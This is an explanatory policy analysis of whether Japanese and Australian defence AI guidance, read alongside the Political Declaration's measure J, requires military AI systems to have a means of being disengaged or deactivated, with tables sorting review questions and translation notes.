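# Stopping military AI: what Japanese and Australian defence guidance requires

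## What a requirement to stop military AI would say

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in satellite and radar images, to suggest courses of action to commanders, to steer uncrewed aircraft and boats, and to plan repairs and supply. Most recent systems use machine learning, in which software derives rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such software can go wrong in ways its makers did not foresee, especially in conditions unlike its training data. If that happens while the software controls a weapon, or advises somebody who does, people need a way to stop it.

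The defence establishments of Japan and Australia have both published guidance for people who build military AI, Australia in 2021 and Japan in 2024 and 2025. The guidance covers many topics, including law, bias, training and record-keeping. The question here is whether any of it requires a project to build in a way to halt the system or switch it off.

### Disengaging and deactivating

Stopping a military AI system can mean disengaging it or deactivating it. Disengaging a system means making it break off what it is doing, though it may stay switched on. For example, if an armed drone is closing on a truck and the operator sees a child beside it, she can order the drone to break off. The drone turns away but keeps flying with its cameras running. Deactivating a system means switching it off, or switching off its AI function. If a program that marks likely targets on a headquarters map starts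 marking ambulances, an officer can shut it down, and the staff go back to marking the map by hand.

Neither act guarantees the other. Shutting down the targeting program does not stop a missile already on its way to a target the program picked. Deactivating can also be the more dangerous choice, because a drone that depends on AI to stay in the air may crash if somebody turns the AI off over a town. A designer has to decide which act a system needs, and at which point in its use. The term "stop function" covers any built-in means of doing either, whether a person or the system triggers it.

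Speed makes both acts hard. The weapon may fire before a person can notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and act. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in the Australian document *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, write that human intervention can be counterproductive where the tempo is high. They give the example of automatic countermeasures, which answer an incoming attack faster than a human can react. A stop button on such a system is of little use within a single engagement, though an operator could still press it before the next one. They also write that people who have only seen a machine work reliably do not learn its limits, and that their own skills may fade as they rely on it. Such an operator may not recognise when to press the button. A system that stops itself avoids the delay of human reaction, but only if it can detect its own fault, and the fault may be in the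 part that detects faults.

An order to break off has to reach the machine by radio, and distance, terrain, seawater or enemy jamming can all interfere. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand whether the system will carry on, circle, go home or shut down when it loses contact. Every option has drawbacks. For example, an enemy can use a jammer to defeat a drone that abandons its attack whenever the link drops, but nobody can call the drone back if it carries on. An enemy might also try to take over the channel for stop orders and use it.

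### The safeguard in the Political Declaration

One international text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, includes wording for both acts. The United States developed the declaration, which is not legally binding. States unveiled it in The Hague on 16 February 2023, and on 1 November the US vice president announced that 32 states had endorsed it. This history comes from the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), an article from the US Military Academy's centre on the law of war.

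The declaration consists mainly of ten measures, lettered A to J. The endorsing states believe armed forces should adopt these measures, and they promise to implement them. Under measure J, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failures in military AI, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

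In measure J, "such as" introduces the two abilities and "for example" introduces the two acts, so disengaging and deactivating are examples of a response, which is itself an example of a safeguard. A state could respond to a misbehaving system in another way, such as confining it to a smaller area or having a person approve every shot from then on, and still claim to have followed measure J.

The measure also applies only when a system behaves in a way nobody intended. A drone that attacks the kind of truck it was built to attack is behaving as intended, even if the driver has just climbed out with his hands up. A commander who wants to call off that attack needs a way to disengage the drone, but measure J, read literally, does not cover that case. The declaration's account of autonomy does not help either. It describes autonomy as a spectrum that involves "a system operating without further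 human intervention after activation". A machine can fit that description and still accept an order to stop, but only if somebody has built in the means to do so.

The United States had used firmer words three years earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* set out a "governable" principle in 2020. It committed the department to designing AI capabilities that fulfil their intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle does not qualify these abilities with "for example". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such a system. The department now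 keeps the announcement in an archive and warns that material there may be out of date, so the announcement is more useful as an example of how to word such a rule than as a guide to current American policy.

### A test for sorting texts

Defence documents contain many sentences that come close to requiring a stop function. Three questions help to sort them. The questions are a reading aid and do not come from either government.

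1. Does the text contain the act of stopping, in whatever words: disengage, deactivate, halt, abort, switch off?
2. Does the duty concern the machine, or only the people around it? A rule that operators must be ready to halt a system is about training and orders. A rule that the system must halt on command is about design.
3. Does a project fail if its system lacks the function?

A text sets a *design requirement* if it names the act of stopping, applies it to the machine and requires every project to include it. It sets a less demanding *review criterion* if it requires reviewers to judge a project on a question but does not specify which function would answer it. The question may be about stopping, or it may be a wider one that a stop function is only one way to answer. Either way, a project without a stop function can pass if it persuades the reviewers by other means. A text with neither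 a design requirement nor a review criterion does not address stopping, however much it covers ethics.

Some invented sentences show how the sorting goes:

| Invented wording | Stopping in the text? | Machine or people? | Does a project without the function fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The aircraft must break off an attack within two seconds of an operator's order." | Yes | Machine | Yes | Design requirement |
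| "Reviewers must ask how an operator would halt the aircraft, and judge the answer." | Yes | Machine | Only if the reviewers reject the answer | Review criterion |
| "Operators must learn when to halt the aircraft." | Yes | People | No | Silence about the machine |
| "The aircraft must remain under appropriate human control." | No | Machine | Unclear | General duty that may imply stopping |
| "Developers must record where the training data came from." | No | People | No | Silence |

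Measure J does well on the first question. It does reasonably well on the second because its safeguards include abilities to act on deployed systems, although states have to provide them. It fails the third because a state may choose a different response. The American principle fully satisfies the first two. Whether it satisfies the third depends on whatever rules the department made to carry it out, because the announcement doesn't cover what happens to a project that ignores the principle.

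The fourth row of the table is the difficult one, because defence documents contain many duties to keep AI "safe" or under human "control", and not all of them require a stop function. Some measures provide control or safety without letting anyone call off an attack that has begun. A commander can limit the area, the time and the kinds of target before launch, or approve each shot during use. An engineer can add a second sensor or software that flags unfamiliar inputs.

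But it would be just as wrong to treat such duties as saying nothing about stopping. If an operator can watch a machine do the wrong thing but cannot interrupt it, most people would hesitate to say she controls it, and a reviewer could reasonably refuse to. So a general duty of control or safety needs its own note, as a duty that may imply stopping. If the duty is written as a question reviewers must ask, it is also a review criterion, and the note records that the question does not mention stopping. How much the duty implies then depends on who interprets it and whether that person can reject a project.

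### The three documents and their force

The answer to the third question depends on whether a requirement is binding or applied in practice, as well as on its wording. Even "must" changes little in a document that binds nobody, and a committee can end a project by applying a "should". The Japanese and Australian texts differ considerably in this respect.

Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), on 2 July 2024. It has 28 numbered pages and a short summary in front. In the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (2024), the minister presented the policy as a guideline for promoting the use of AI and linked it to new ways of warfare and a shrinking population. The ministry wrote it for readers inside and outside the organisation, to give separate projects a common direction, win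 the understanding of the public and of other countries, and let companies foresee what the ministry would be looking for. In it, the ministry promises to pursue AI that has "controllability", meaning that a human can control it, and to write a separate guideline for research and development. The ministry calls the document a compass in the closing lines, which is a fair description, because the policy gives direction but does not set up a review that a project could fail.

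The ministry has since revised the Basic Policy. On 27 November 2026 it published a Defence AI Vision, according to a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. The new policy has the principle that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which is stronger than the older policy's "human involvement must be ensured". Earlier that month, in Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*, Defence Minister Koizumi described the update as guidelines for ministry staff and members of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military. UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*, which relays an account in The Japan Times, adds that the ministry does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate outside human control. Neither this account nor Kyodo's mentions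 a stop function, but that is weak evidence that the new policy lacks one, since short news reports tend to leave out technical provisions. The principles they describe include human judgement and responsibility, compliance with the law, safety and reliability, and avoiding too much dependence on particular products or vendors. As reported, those on human judgement and on safety are general duties that may imply stopping. The 2024 text remains the one to read alongside the research and development guideline, because the guideline carries out that policy.

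That guideline followed on 6 June 2025, the date of the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025). The Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, has 13 pages, and the ministry's provisional English translation, the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development of AI-Equipped Defense Systems*, has 17 pages and an appendix. The guideline is version 1 of what the ministry calls a "living document". It is written for the "implementers" who plan and carry out research and development on defence equipment that uses AI, from the first concept to the end of development.

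Japan's Ministry of Defense describes the Guideline as something that implementers "should comply with", but adds in the conclusion that each project will be designed flexibly with the Guideline as a guide. Jiji Press' *ＡＩ兵器審査、客観性が課題＝データ開示、企業協力も不可欠* points out that the Guideline has no legal force, so the ministry might have to write disclosure terms into its contracts if it wants to see a company's training data or algorithms. The same report questions the objectivity of the reviews, because the ministry judges its own projects and outside experts only give opinions. Inside the ministry, though, the Guideline has consequences. If the AI in a planned system affects a destructive function, the project must pass a legal and policy review (Requirement A) or the ministry cancels it. A project that passes goes on to a technical review (Requirement B). A missing function could therefore count against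 a system, depending on the exact wording of the two requirements. The background chapter of the Guideline also reprints the ten measures of the Political Declaration, including J, and counts 58 endorsing states as of December 2024. The ministry writes there that endorsing states "are required to implement" the measures although the declaration is not legally binding, but the requirements that projects themselves have to meet are A and B.

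The Australian document has the weakest standing of the three. Australia's Department of Defence (2021) released *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (the Method) on 16 February 2021. It is technical report DSTG-TR-3786 of the Defence Science and Technology Group, the department's research arm. It grew out of a workshop that 104 people from 45 organisations attended in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. Devitt and colleagues wrote it for people who develop AI for Defence, in the department and in industry. Its tools are a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger programmes, a formal plan that contractors write.

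A notice on the Method's cover states that the document only records the outcomes of the workshop and that Defence has not adopted it as an official position. The executive summary adds that the Australian Government as a whole has not adopted it either. The Method does not propose a set of ethical principles; it provides questions to ask and topics to consider. Australia's Department of Defence was just as careful in its release, which describes the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy and doctrine. In the same release, Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then Head of Air Force Capability, spoke of applying the tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones, so the department clearly had practical use in mind. But a project team that ignored the Method would not break any rule set by the Method itself. It would bind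 people only if a contract, an order or a later policy adopted it.

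## Japan's 2024 Basic Policy on AI

Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote the Basic Policy to expand the use of AI across the ministry and the Self-Defense Forces. The longest of its three parts deals largely with data, cloud storage, training courses and hiring. The second part has a section on risk, and the pages on research and development also discuss it, so a rule on stopping military AI would most likely appear in one of those places.

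The ministry uses "AI" mainly to mean machine learning, and it acknowledges the technology's limits. Accuracy drops if the training data do not match the conditions of use, and answers are less dependable in unprecedented situations. AI also cannot take in everything going on around people and work out which problem needs solving. The ministry therefore considers a job suitable for AI if people have already identified the problem, there is a right answer or something that looks like one, AI has a function that can solve the problem, and there are enough good data to learn from. These conditions help a unit decide whether to use AI, but they do not cover what happens if the AI goes wrong later.

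The ministry then names seven fields in which it will concentrate its efforts:

1. Target detection and identification, using radar tracks, satellite images and aerial images.
2. Collection and analysis of information from the internet, social media and sensors.
3. Command and control, where AI would work out courses of action, refine targeting and give commanders options in time to use them.
4. Logistics, such as predicting repairs and planning transport.
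5. Uncrewed systems, where AI would steer the vehicles, decide their actions and help them work with crewed equipment.
6. Cybersecurity, including the defence of AI models against attack.
7. Office work.

The ministry also encourages units to try AI in a wide range of other fields. The policy has the same general rules for forecasting programs and uncrewed boats, although stopping them requires different things. Staff can close a faulty forecasting program and go back to a spreadsheet, but an uncrewed boat at sea needs a way to receive an order to stop and act on it.

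### Support for human judgement

The policy's main rule is that AI supports human judgement and that people must remain involved in its use. The defence ministry backs this rule with two civilian documents. A set of government principles from 2019 describes AI as an advanced tool that assists people. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, is voluntary guidance for anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in their work. The defence ministry quotes the guidelines' advice to consider bringing in human judgement instead of letting AI decide alone.

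The fairness section of the civilian guidelines advises considering human involvement to prevent unfair results. The defence ministry turned this advice into a general rule and made it firmer by treating human involvement as necessary.

Human involvement can still fall well short of a stop function. A commander who picks one of three attack plans suggested by AI is involved in the decision, even if no one can call off the attack afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes the policy's approach as "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person takes part in each decision. Tomida Haruka, who wrote it, is a defence ministry official but was giving her own views. The policy's wording is looser than her description because it does not specify when the person takes part.

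That gap matters most for uncrewed systems. The ministry wants AI to decide what these vehicles do and to make them more autonomous, but it does not explain how such decisions support human judgement once the vehicle is on its way. It repeats Japan's position that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. A weapon could stay within that limit because a person chose the target, even if nobody could recall it after launch.

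The ministry has kept the rule while pressing for faster and wider use. On 4 September 2026 it presented an analysis of the conflict between Iran and the US-Israeli camp, summarised in Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). According to the analysis, US forces made decisions faster by using AI to select targets and means of attack. The ministry concluded that the Self-Defense Forces must keep up, and an official warned that working with the US military would otherwise be difficult. The ministry called for maximum use of AI while maintaining human involvement, and planned to reflect this in a revision of the government's three main security documents by the end of the year.

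Those two aims are hard to combine. The faster staff have to approve targets, the less reliable each approval is as a check, and the more important it is to be able to interrupt an attack that someone approved by mistake. Jiji's short report does not cover how people would remain involved at that pace.

### The passages nearest to stopping

The Japanese words to look for are *teishi* (停止, halting) and *mukoka* (無効化, disabling). Neither occurs anywhere in the Basic Policy. Nor do *chushi* (中止, calling off) and *chudan* (中断, breaking off). A word search can miss a rule that describes stopping in some other way, so the passages on control and safety need reading as well. These five come nearest:

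| Passage, in paraphrase | Page | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports human judgement, and people must remain involved. | 8 | The ministry's, with support from civilian documents |
| Ensure that humans can control the AI, including objective monitoring and response as necessary, in light of its nature and use. | 11 | Civilian guidelines, edited |
| Work out what to do if something compromises safety, and be ready to do it promptly. | 11 | Civilian guidelines, edited |
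| Consider ways, such as guardrails, to minimise risks such as loss of control of linked robots. | 23 | Civilian guidelines, edited |
| Pursue research and development of AI that is reliable and robust and that humans can control. | 24 | The ministry's |

The policy uses the word "controllability" (*seigyo kanosei*) only twice, in the second and fifth passages. The summary at the front of the policy and the ministry's presentation slides both mention human involvement but do not use the word. The fifth passage is a commitment at the end of the section on research and development.

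The third passage is about preparation. A unit could satisfy it with a written procedure, a telephone number and a trained duty officer. If the procedure includes shutting the system down, someone must have made shutdown possible, but the passage does not specify what the response must be.

In the fourth passage, a guardrail is a technical limit that keeps an AI system's output or behaviour within bounds. An emergency stop is an obvious way to deal with loss of control of a factory robot arm. A speed cap or a fence around the arm would also reduce the risk, and the passage only calls for developers to consider such methods.

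### What the ministry took from the civilian guidelines

The ministry labels the three borrowed passages as quoted and edited. It warns that the civilian guidelines address everyone who uses AI in business, do not necessarily match developments in defence, and should not apply to the ministry in full. But it presents the ideas it selected as important for its own work, so they should be read as relevant to its policy, even though the guidelines are not binding and the ministry treats them as one reference among several.

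The main part of the April 2024 civilian guidelines contains no clause requiring a stop function, so the ministry did not remove one when it edited the material it took from them.

In the original, the need for controllability depends partly on the severity and likelihood of harm, and the two civilian ministries mention violations of rights and "unintended AI behaviors" there. The defence ministry dropped those words, which were close to measure J of the Political Declaration, which also deals with unintended behaviour. However, the dropped words only help a developer judge how much control to provide, not what that control should be able to do.

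The defence ministry also left out two neighbouring items on safety. One calls for organisations to analyse risks and take countermeasures, and the other calls for them to prepare measures for hazards to people, property and the environment. A stop function could be one of those measures, but neither item requires it.

The civilian guidelines mention stopping as a harm in their section on security, which says organisations should prevent unauthorised manipulation from changing an AI system's behaviour or stopping it. Armed forces similarly worry that an enemy could take over the channel for stop orders. But a designer who followed only the guidelines' security advice would prevent outsiders from stopping the system and have no reason to let its own operator stop it.

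Contractors who consult the civilian guidelines for something more specific to defence will be directed back to the Basic Policy. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists it as the reference for defence in an appendix of useful guidance for each industry. The civilian guidelines have since changed as well, and the two civilian ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) is dated 31 March 2026. This section uses the 2024 text of the Basic Policy.

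### Japan's endorsement of the Political Declaration

Japan announced its support for the Political Declaration in November 2023, and the ministry notes this twice in the Basic Policy, counting 46 states that had joined by then. In describing the measures states should take, the ministry singles out one safeguard: using processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. It does not mention disengaging or deactivating systems.

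Monitoring and stopping are different safeguards. Monitoring can show that a system's emergency stop still works, but it can also show that a sensor or warning light still works on a system that nobody can stop.

Japan endorsed the declaration as a whole, and the ministry follows its example with the Japanese equivalent of "etc.", so the choice of example does not mean that Japan rejected the rest. The ministry also undertakes to work out how to give concrete form to Japan's international commitments in research and development. Those commitments include measure J, so the policy incorporates it by reference. The measure is as weak in the policy as it is in the declaration, which mentions stopping only as an example.

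### Whether controllability implies a stop function

Controllability arguably implies a stop function without further wording. On page 11, control includes response as well as monitoring, so monitoring alone is not enough. The commitment on page 24 is not qualified by "as necessary", and it describes the AI itself, so it applies to the machine as well as the staff around it.

There are good objections. On page 11, the phrase "as necessary" applies most naturally to monitoring and response, so even those are conditional. The provisional English translation of the civilian guidelines applies the phrase to control itself, which weakens the duty further. A developer could also claim to provide control through limits set before launch. On page 24, the ministry promises only to pursue a kind of research, not to cancel a project that produces something else.

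The argument is strongest for an armed drone that its operator may need to call back after launch. It is much weaker for a program that suggests courses of action, because a commander keeps control by ignoring them. Even for the drone, the word doesn't make clear whether the operator must be able to disengage it, deactivate it or both, so the designer has to work that out.

The policy treats controllability as a general duty that may imply stopping an AI system. Controllability is not a design requirement or a review criterion, because the policy does not mention stopping or require any reviewer to ask about control.

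### The promise of a later guideline

The ministry's defenders could argue that a policy covering everything from office work to uncrewed aircraft is a poor place to list a weapon's functions, and that the ministry promised a separate guideline for that purpose. Tomida, writing for RSIS, also expected the guideline to offer "some metrics regarding required technologies and safety measures". She wanted it to balance safety against innovation and make it easier for companies to join defence projects.

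The reply explains well why the policy doesn't mention stop functions, and it is a reason not to read the omission as a decision against them. But it doesn't show that the ministry had to leave them out. The US defence department's 2020 principles were just as general and much shorter, yet they included the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The Japanese ministry could have added a similar phrase to its commitment on page 24 without going into engineering detail.

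The promised guideline was also limited to research and development of equipment that uses AI, and its review questions apply at that stage. For the equipment's whole life, including its introduction and operation, the ministry said only that it would keep studying measures to ensure responsible use. If the ministry buys a finished program for a headquarters and does no development work on it, the guideline may never apply, and the Basic Policy does not require anyone to ask how to switch the program off.

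## Japan's 2025 guideline for AI-equipped equipment

The guideline that the ministry promised in 2024 grew out of a diplomatic argument about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. States have discussed these lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has led the discussions since 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war) applies to such weapons and that humans remain responsible. When the Guideline came out in June 2025, the states still had not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

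In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted an Austrian proposal for a report on lethal autonomous weapons, and the UN asked its members for their views. Japan sent a working paper in May 2024. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Defense, Japan said in the paper that it will not develop or operate weapons whose use international or domestic law forbids. Japan has also argued in these discussions that no state should develop or use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement.

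The ministry based the Guideline's requirements on that paper. The diplomats were arguing over whether a machine may kill without a human decision, which helps to explain why the ministry's toughest test is whether a human takes part. A weapon can pass that test and still malfunction after a human has launched it. The ministry covers malfunctions in separate technical questions, but it does not specify what happens to a project if the answers are poor.

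### Sorting projects by destructive effect

Like the Basic Policy, the Guideline covers only machine learning, and it mainly concerns projects that build a prototype. A torpedo that finds ships using rules an engineer wrote falls outside it, even if nobody can recall the torpedo after launch.

The first step is to ask whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability. If it does not, the system counts as low-risk and the project's own office checks it. If it does, the project goes to the legal and policy review. A project that passes counts as high-risk and moves on to the technical review.

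The overview slides in Japan's Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) show four research projects, with their fiscal years:

- a combat-support uncrewed surface vessel (2024 to 2030)
- a long-endurance uncrewed underwater vehicle (2019 to 2024)
- a system of uncrewed ground vehicles (2025 to 2027)
- AI for uncrewed aircraft (2022 to 2027)

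In the drawing, some ground vehicles carry supplies or patients, and others destroy enemy ground vehicles. AI that steers a patient carrier would presumably be classed as low-risk, while AI that helps to attack another vehicle would have to go through both reviews.

Japan's fiscal year begins in April, so the underwater project had ended by the time the Guideline appeared, and the vessel and aircraft projects were already running. For projects that had started, the ministry promises only to consider each case in light of the Guideline's intent and the progress of the work. At most one of the four projects, the one on ground vehicles, could have followed the whole procedure from the start.

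A machine may need a stop function even if it has no destructive capability. Jiji Press reported in October 2026 that Japan's Ministry of Defense had decided to research transport ships that would use AI and automatic navigation to judge weather and waves and choose a route. The AI would not affect any weapon, so the project would probably count as low-risk. But a loaded transport ship heading for a ferry must be stopped as urgently as many weapons, and under the Guideline only the project's own office would have to consider this.

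Headquarters software is harder to classify, and its classification decides whether anybody outside the project office reviews it. A program that recommends targets does not fire anything itself. In the Japanese original, Japan's Ministry of Defense asks about destructive functions "within the system" (*shisutemu-nai*, システム内), which the English translation renders as "within the system in which the equipment is included". If the system is the software alone, it contains no destructive function and the program is low-risk. If the system is the whole network that connects the software to a missile launcher, the program's output clearly affects a destructive function. The English wording fits the wider reading better, but the ministry offers it as a provisional translation for reference only.

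### Two reviews and a self-assessment

| Step | When | Who judges | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and policy review | At the concept stage, before the project starts | A ministry meeting that takes overall decisions on AI-equipped systems, with legal experts and the offices responsible for legal matters | The ministry cancels an ineligible project; an eligible one becomes high-risk |
| Technical review, for high-risk systems | Before project start, design approval, testing and operation | A meeting of ministry staff with specialist knowledge of AI, who seek outside experts' opinions as necessary | None |
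| Self-assessment, for low-risk systems | At progress meetings and similar occasions | The project's own office | None |

In the legal and policy review, the meeting's members ask the office that will run the project what functions it plans and how it expects people to use the system. If they find the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it. The Japanese word for this is *toriyame* (取止め), used for dropping a plan. Cancelling a project prevents a prohibited weapon from being built, but it doesn't provide a way to stop a weapon that passes the review.

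The reviewers see the project before there is a design, and the team's concept may or may not say that the operator can abort an attack. The ministry intends to keep checking both sets of requirements at milestones until development ends, so a team that promised an abort function and later dropped it could face questions about the change.

In the technical review, reviewers are to confirm that a prototype has the functions it needs to keep meeting the legal and policy requirements once it is in service, and that the team has taken suitable measures against risk. A reviewer who wants a stop function could argue that a particular weapon cannot keep meeting those requirements unless its operator can call it back. This argument would carry the most weight before design approval, when the team can still choose a radio and decide what the vehicle does when it loses contact. Once testing has begun,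 the team may have to rebuild the prototype to make such changes.

The ministry ties cancellation only to the legal and policy review. Technical reviewers who are not satisfied with an answer could presumably delay design approval, since one of their reviews comes just before it. But the ministry has left procedural and organisational details to separate rules, and by late November 2026 it did not appear to have published those rules or the outcome of any review.

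Low-risk projects answer the same technical questions as high-risk ones, but the people who answer them also judge the answers. The project office for the AI transport ship might well include an emergency stop because ships' engineers expect one, but the Guideline would not require it, and no outsider would check whether it was missing.

### Design language and review questions

The technical requirements, B-1 to B-7, cover human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and compliance with the law. The ministry phrases several of them as things the team must have designed into the system. For the reviews, it turns each requirement into one or more questions, mostly about whether the team has designed something or defined it clearly. Neither the requirements nor the questions mention halting a system, switching it off or breaking off an attack,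 and nor do the legal and policy requirements, A-1 and A-2.

Four items come closest to a stop function. The last column gives invented answers that address each question as the ministry wrote it, though a strict panel might reject them.

| Item | Requirement, in paraphrase | Review question, in paraphrase | An answer without a stop function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-2 | The system is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. | Does the concept provide for appropriate human judgement and a responsible chain of command? | A commander approves every launch. |
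| B-1 | The design enables operator involvement and appropriate control. | Does the design allow involvement and control at the right time and to the right degree? | The operator sets the area and the time limit, then approves the target. |
| B-2 | Operators have a mechanism for improvement when a malfunction occurs. | Can an operator who notices a malfunction during monitoring remedy it? | The operator marks wrong detections and later loads a corrected model. |
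| B-6 | Mechanisms reduce the risk of malfunction or serious failure. | Has the team designed a safety mechanism for this? | Two sensors must agree before the weapon fires. |

### Human judgement and the chain of command

A-2 has the most force of the four items because failing it ends the project. It tests projects against the rule on human involvement that Japan's Ministry of Defense set in the Basic Policy.

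Under A-2, a Japanese reviewer asks whether human judgement has a place in the process, and a judgement made before launch would be enough. The English translation makes the question look closer to one about stopping the weapon. In it, reviewers ask whether the concept allows human judgement "to intervene", which suggests somebody stepping in to change what the weapon is doing. The Japanese verb is *kaizai suru* (介在する), to be present in between. Japan's Ministry of Defense uses the same verb in the requirement itself, where the translators chose "involve".

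The question is also stricter than the requirement. Read literally, the requirement excludes a lethal weapon only if it lacks an appropriate level of human judgement and also nobody can ensure that it operates within a responsible chain of command. The question requires both safeguards, so a weapon with either fault should fail. Reviewers work from the questions, so a team should prepare for the stricter version.

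A drone that can't receive an order to cease fire has arguably left the chain of command at launch, because a chain of command carries orders to cease fire as well as orders to attack. However, navies and air forces have long used torpedoes and missiles that nobody can recall, and few people would describe those as outside the chain of command. The argument is stronger for a weapon that spends a long time in the air, because a commander's good reasons for launching a drone at noon may no longer apply when it finds a target at six o'clock.

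A-2 is therefore both a general duty that may imply stopping and a review criterion, because the reviewers must ask about it. The ministry describes it as Japan's current policy stance and may revise it if international discussions produce ideas that Japan wants to adopt. Judging by the account UA.News relayed, the Defence AI Vision of November 2026 has not changed that stance.

One of the legal questions under A-1 is whether the concept allows for precautions against harm to civilians, from the selection of a target to the execution of the attack. These precautions are also relevant to stopping a weapon, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which Japan is a party, includes a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A lawyer at the meeting could therefore fairly ask how the crew would cancel an attack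 by this weapon. But shells are not unlawful just because nobody can recall them after firing. The duty falls on people, who can comply in other ways, such as by checking the target again just before launch.

### Control at the right time

B-1 is the best basis for demanding a stop function in the technical review. The review question concerns the machine's design and covers both the timing and the degree of the operator's control. Suppose a drone takes ten minutes to reach its target and civilians often move through the area. The right time for control then includes those ten minutes, and the operator can hardly control the drone in that time unless she can turn it away. A reviewer who reasons this way would reject a design without an abort command.

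The Japanese wording slightly supports this reading. The word for control is *seigyo* (制御), which also appears in the Basic Policy's commitment to controllable AI. The requirement also includes people being able to *taio* (対応) responsibly. The English version has "act responsibly", but *taio* usually means to respond to or deal with something. Japan's Ministry of Defense uses the same word in the Guideline's copy of the Political Declaration for the ability to respond to unintended behaviour. However, *taio* is one of the most common words in Japanese official writing, so the repetition may be accidental.

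*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026) finds considerable emphasis in the Guideline on keeping a human "in" or "on" the loop, though the Guideline uses neither phrase. A human on the loop usually supervises a machine as it works and can override it. If the ministry wants this, every high-risk system needs a way to stop it. But B-1 is equally consistent with a human in the loop, who may do no more than approve the shot.

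The reviewers decide what counts as "appropriate". For a system that shoots down incoming missiles, they might decide that the appropriate time for control is before an officer turns it on, and that nobody needs to be able to interrupt individual shots. That could be sensible, but under the same wording they could also accept a slow attack drone that does not respond to its operator after launch.

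Two further questions in B-1 cover whether the team has clearly defined the roles of the operator and the AI, and the operator's responsibility. They could reveal a design that makes an operator responsible for an attack she cannot stop. The team could respond by giving her an abort command. It could also answer the question clearly without changing the drone, by limiting her responsibility to the decision to launch.

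### Remedies for malfunctions

B-2 concerns what operators understand about a system and whether they rely on it too much. Its last question covers malfunctions that an operator notices while monitoring the system. In the English translation, reviewers ask whether a mechanism enables the operator "to improve the AI system", which is an odd aim when, for example, a drone has just turned towards the wrong vehicle.

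In the original Japanese, the Ministry of Defense asks whether the mechanism makes it possible to *kaizen* (改善, "improve" or "put right") "it", where "it" most naturally refers to the malfunction. A closer translation would be "whether the operator can remedy the malfunction". This is nearer to a stop function, since stopping a faulty machine is often the first step in dealing with the fault, but stopping it does not fix the fault. A designer could therefore provide either an emergency stop or a mechanism for *kaizen* without the other.

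The ministry's explanation in the appendix suggests that the question concerns slower repairs. The ministry links it to new faults that operators find when using a system in real conditions, and recommends a tool that detects drift, a growing difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. For example, a patrol drone trained on summer images may begin to mistake snow-covered rocks for trucks. The operator reports the errors, engineers collect winter images and retrain the model, and the unit installs the new version. This process is useful but takes days or weeks. B-3, the fairness requirement, includes a similar question about improvement when bias appears, and the natural remedy is again better data or a better model.

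B-2 is a review criterion on dealing with malfunctions. Reviewers can use it to ask how the operator would halt the system, but a team can fully answer the ministry's question by describing its maintenance process.

### Safety mechanisms and an outlier detector

Requirement B-6 calls for a *shikumi* (仕組み), an arrangement of any kind, which might be a procedure rather than the emergency stop an engineer will probably think of first. The review question is more concrete and is about an *anzen kiko* (安全機構), a safety mechanism, that reduces malfunctions, serious failures and accidents.

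Accidents appear in the B-6 question but not in the requirement. This matters because an emergency stop can prevent a malfunction from ending in an accident, though it does not make the malfunction less likely. A team could therefore offer a stop function as its answer to B-6 and expect the panel to accept it. The team could equally offer a speed limit, a second sensor, or software that blocks firing near a marked hospital. Like measure J, B-6 covers only things that go wrong with the system, so it gives a commander no way to call off an attack by a drone that is working as intended.

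Japan's Ministry of Defense took its examples of how to check the technical requirements from the RAI (responsible AI) Toolkit, a collection of mostly open-source tools from the U.S. Department of Defense. The Guideline's appendix lists fourteen tools as reference information. The one for B-6 is PyOD (Python Outlier Detection), a free software library that the ministry considers useful for designing safety mechanisms.

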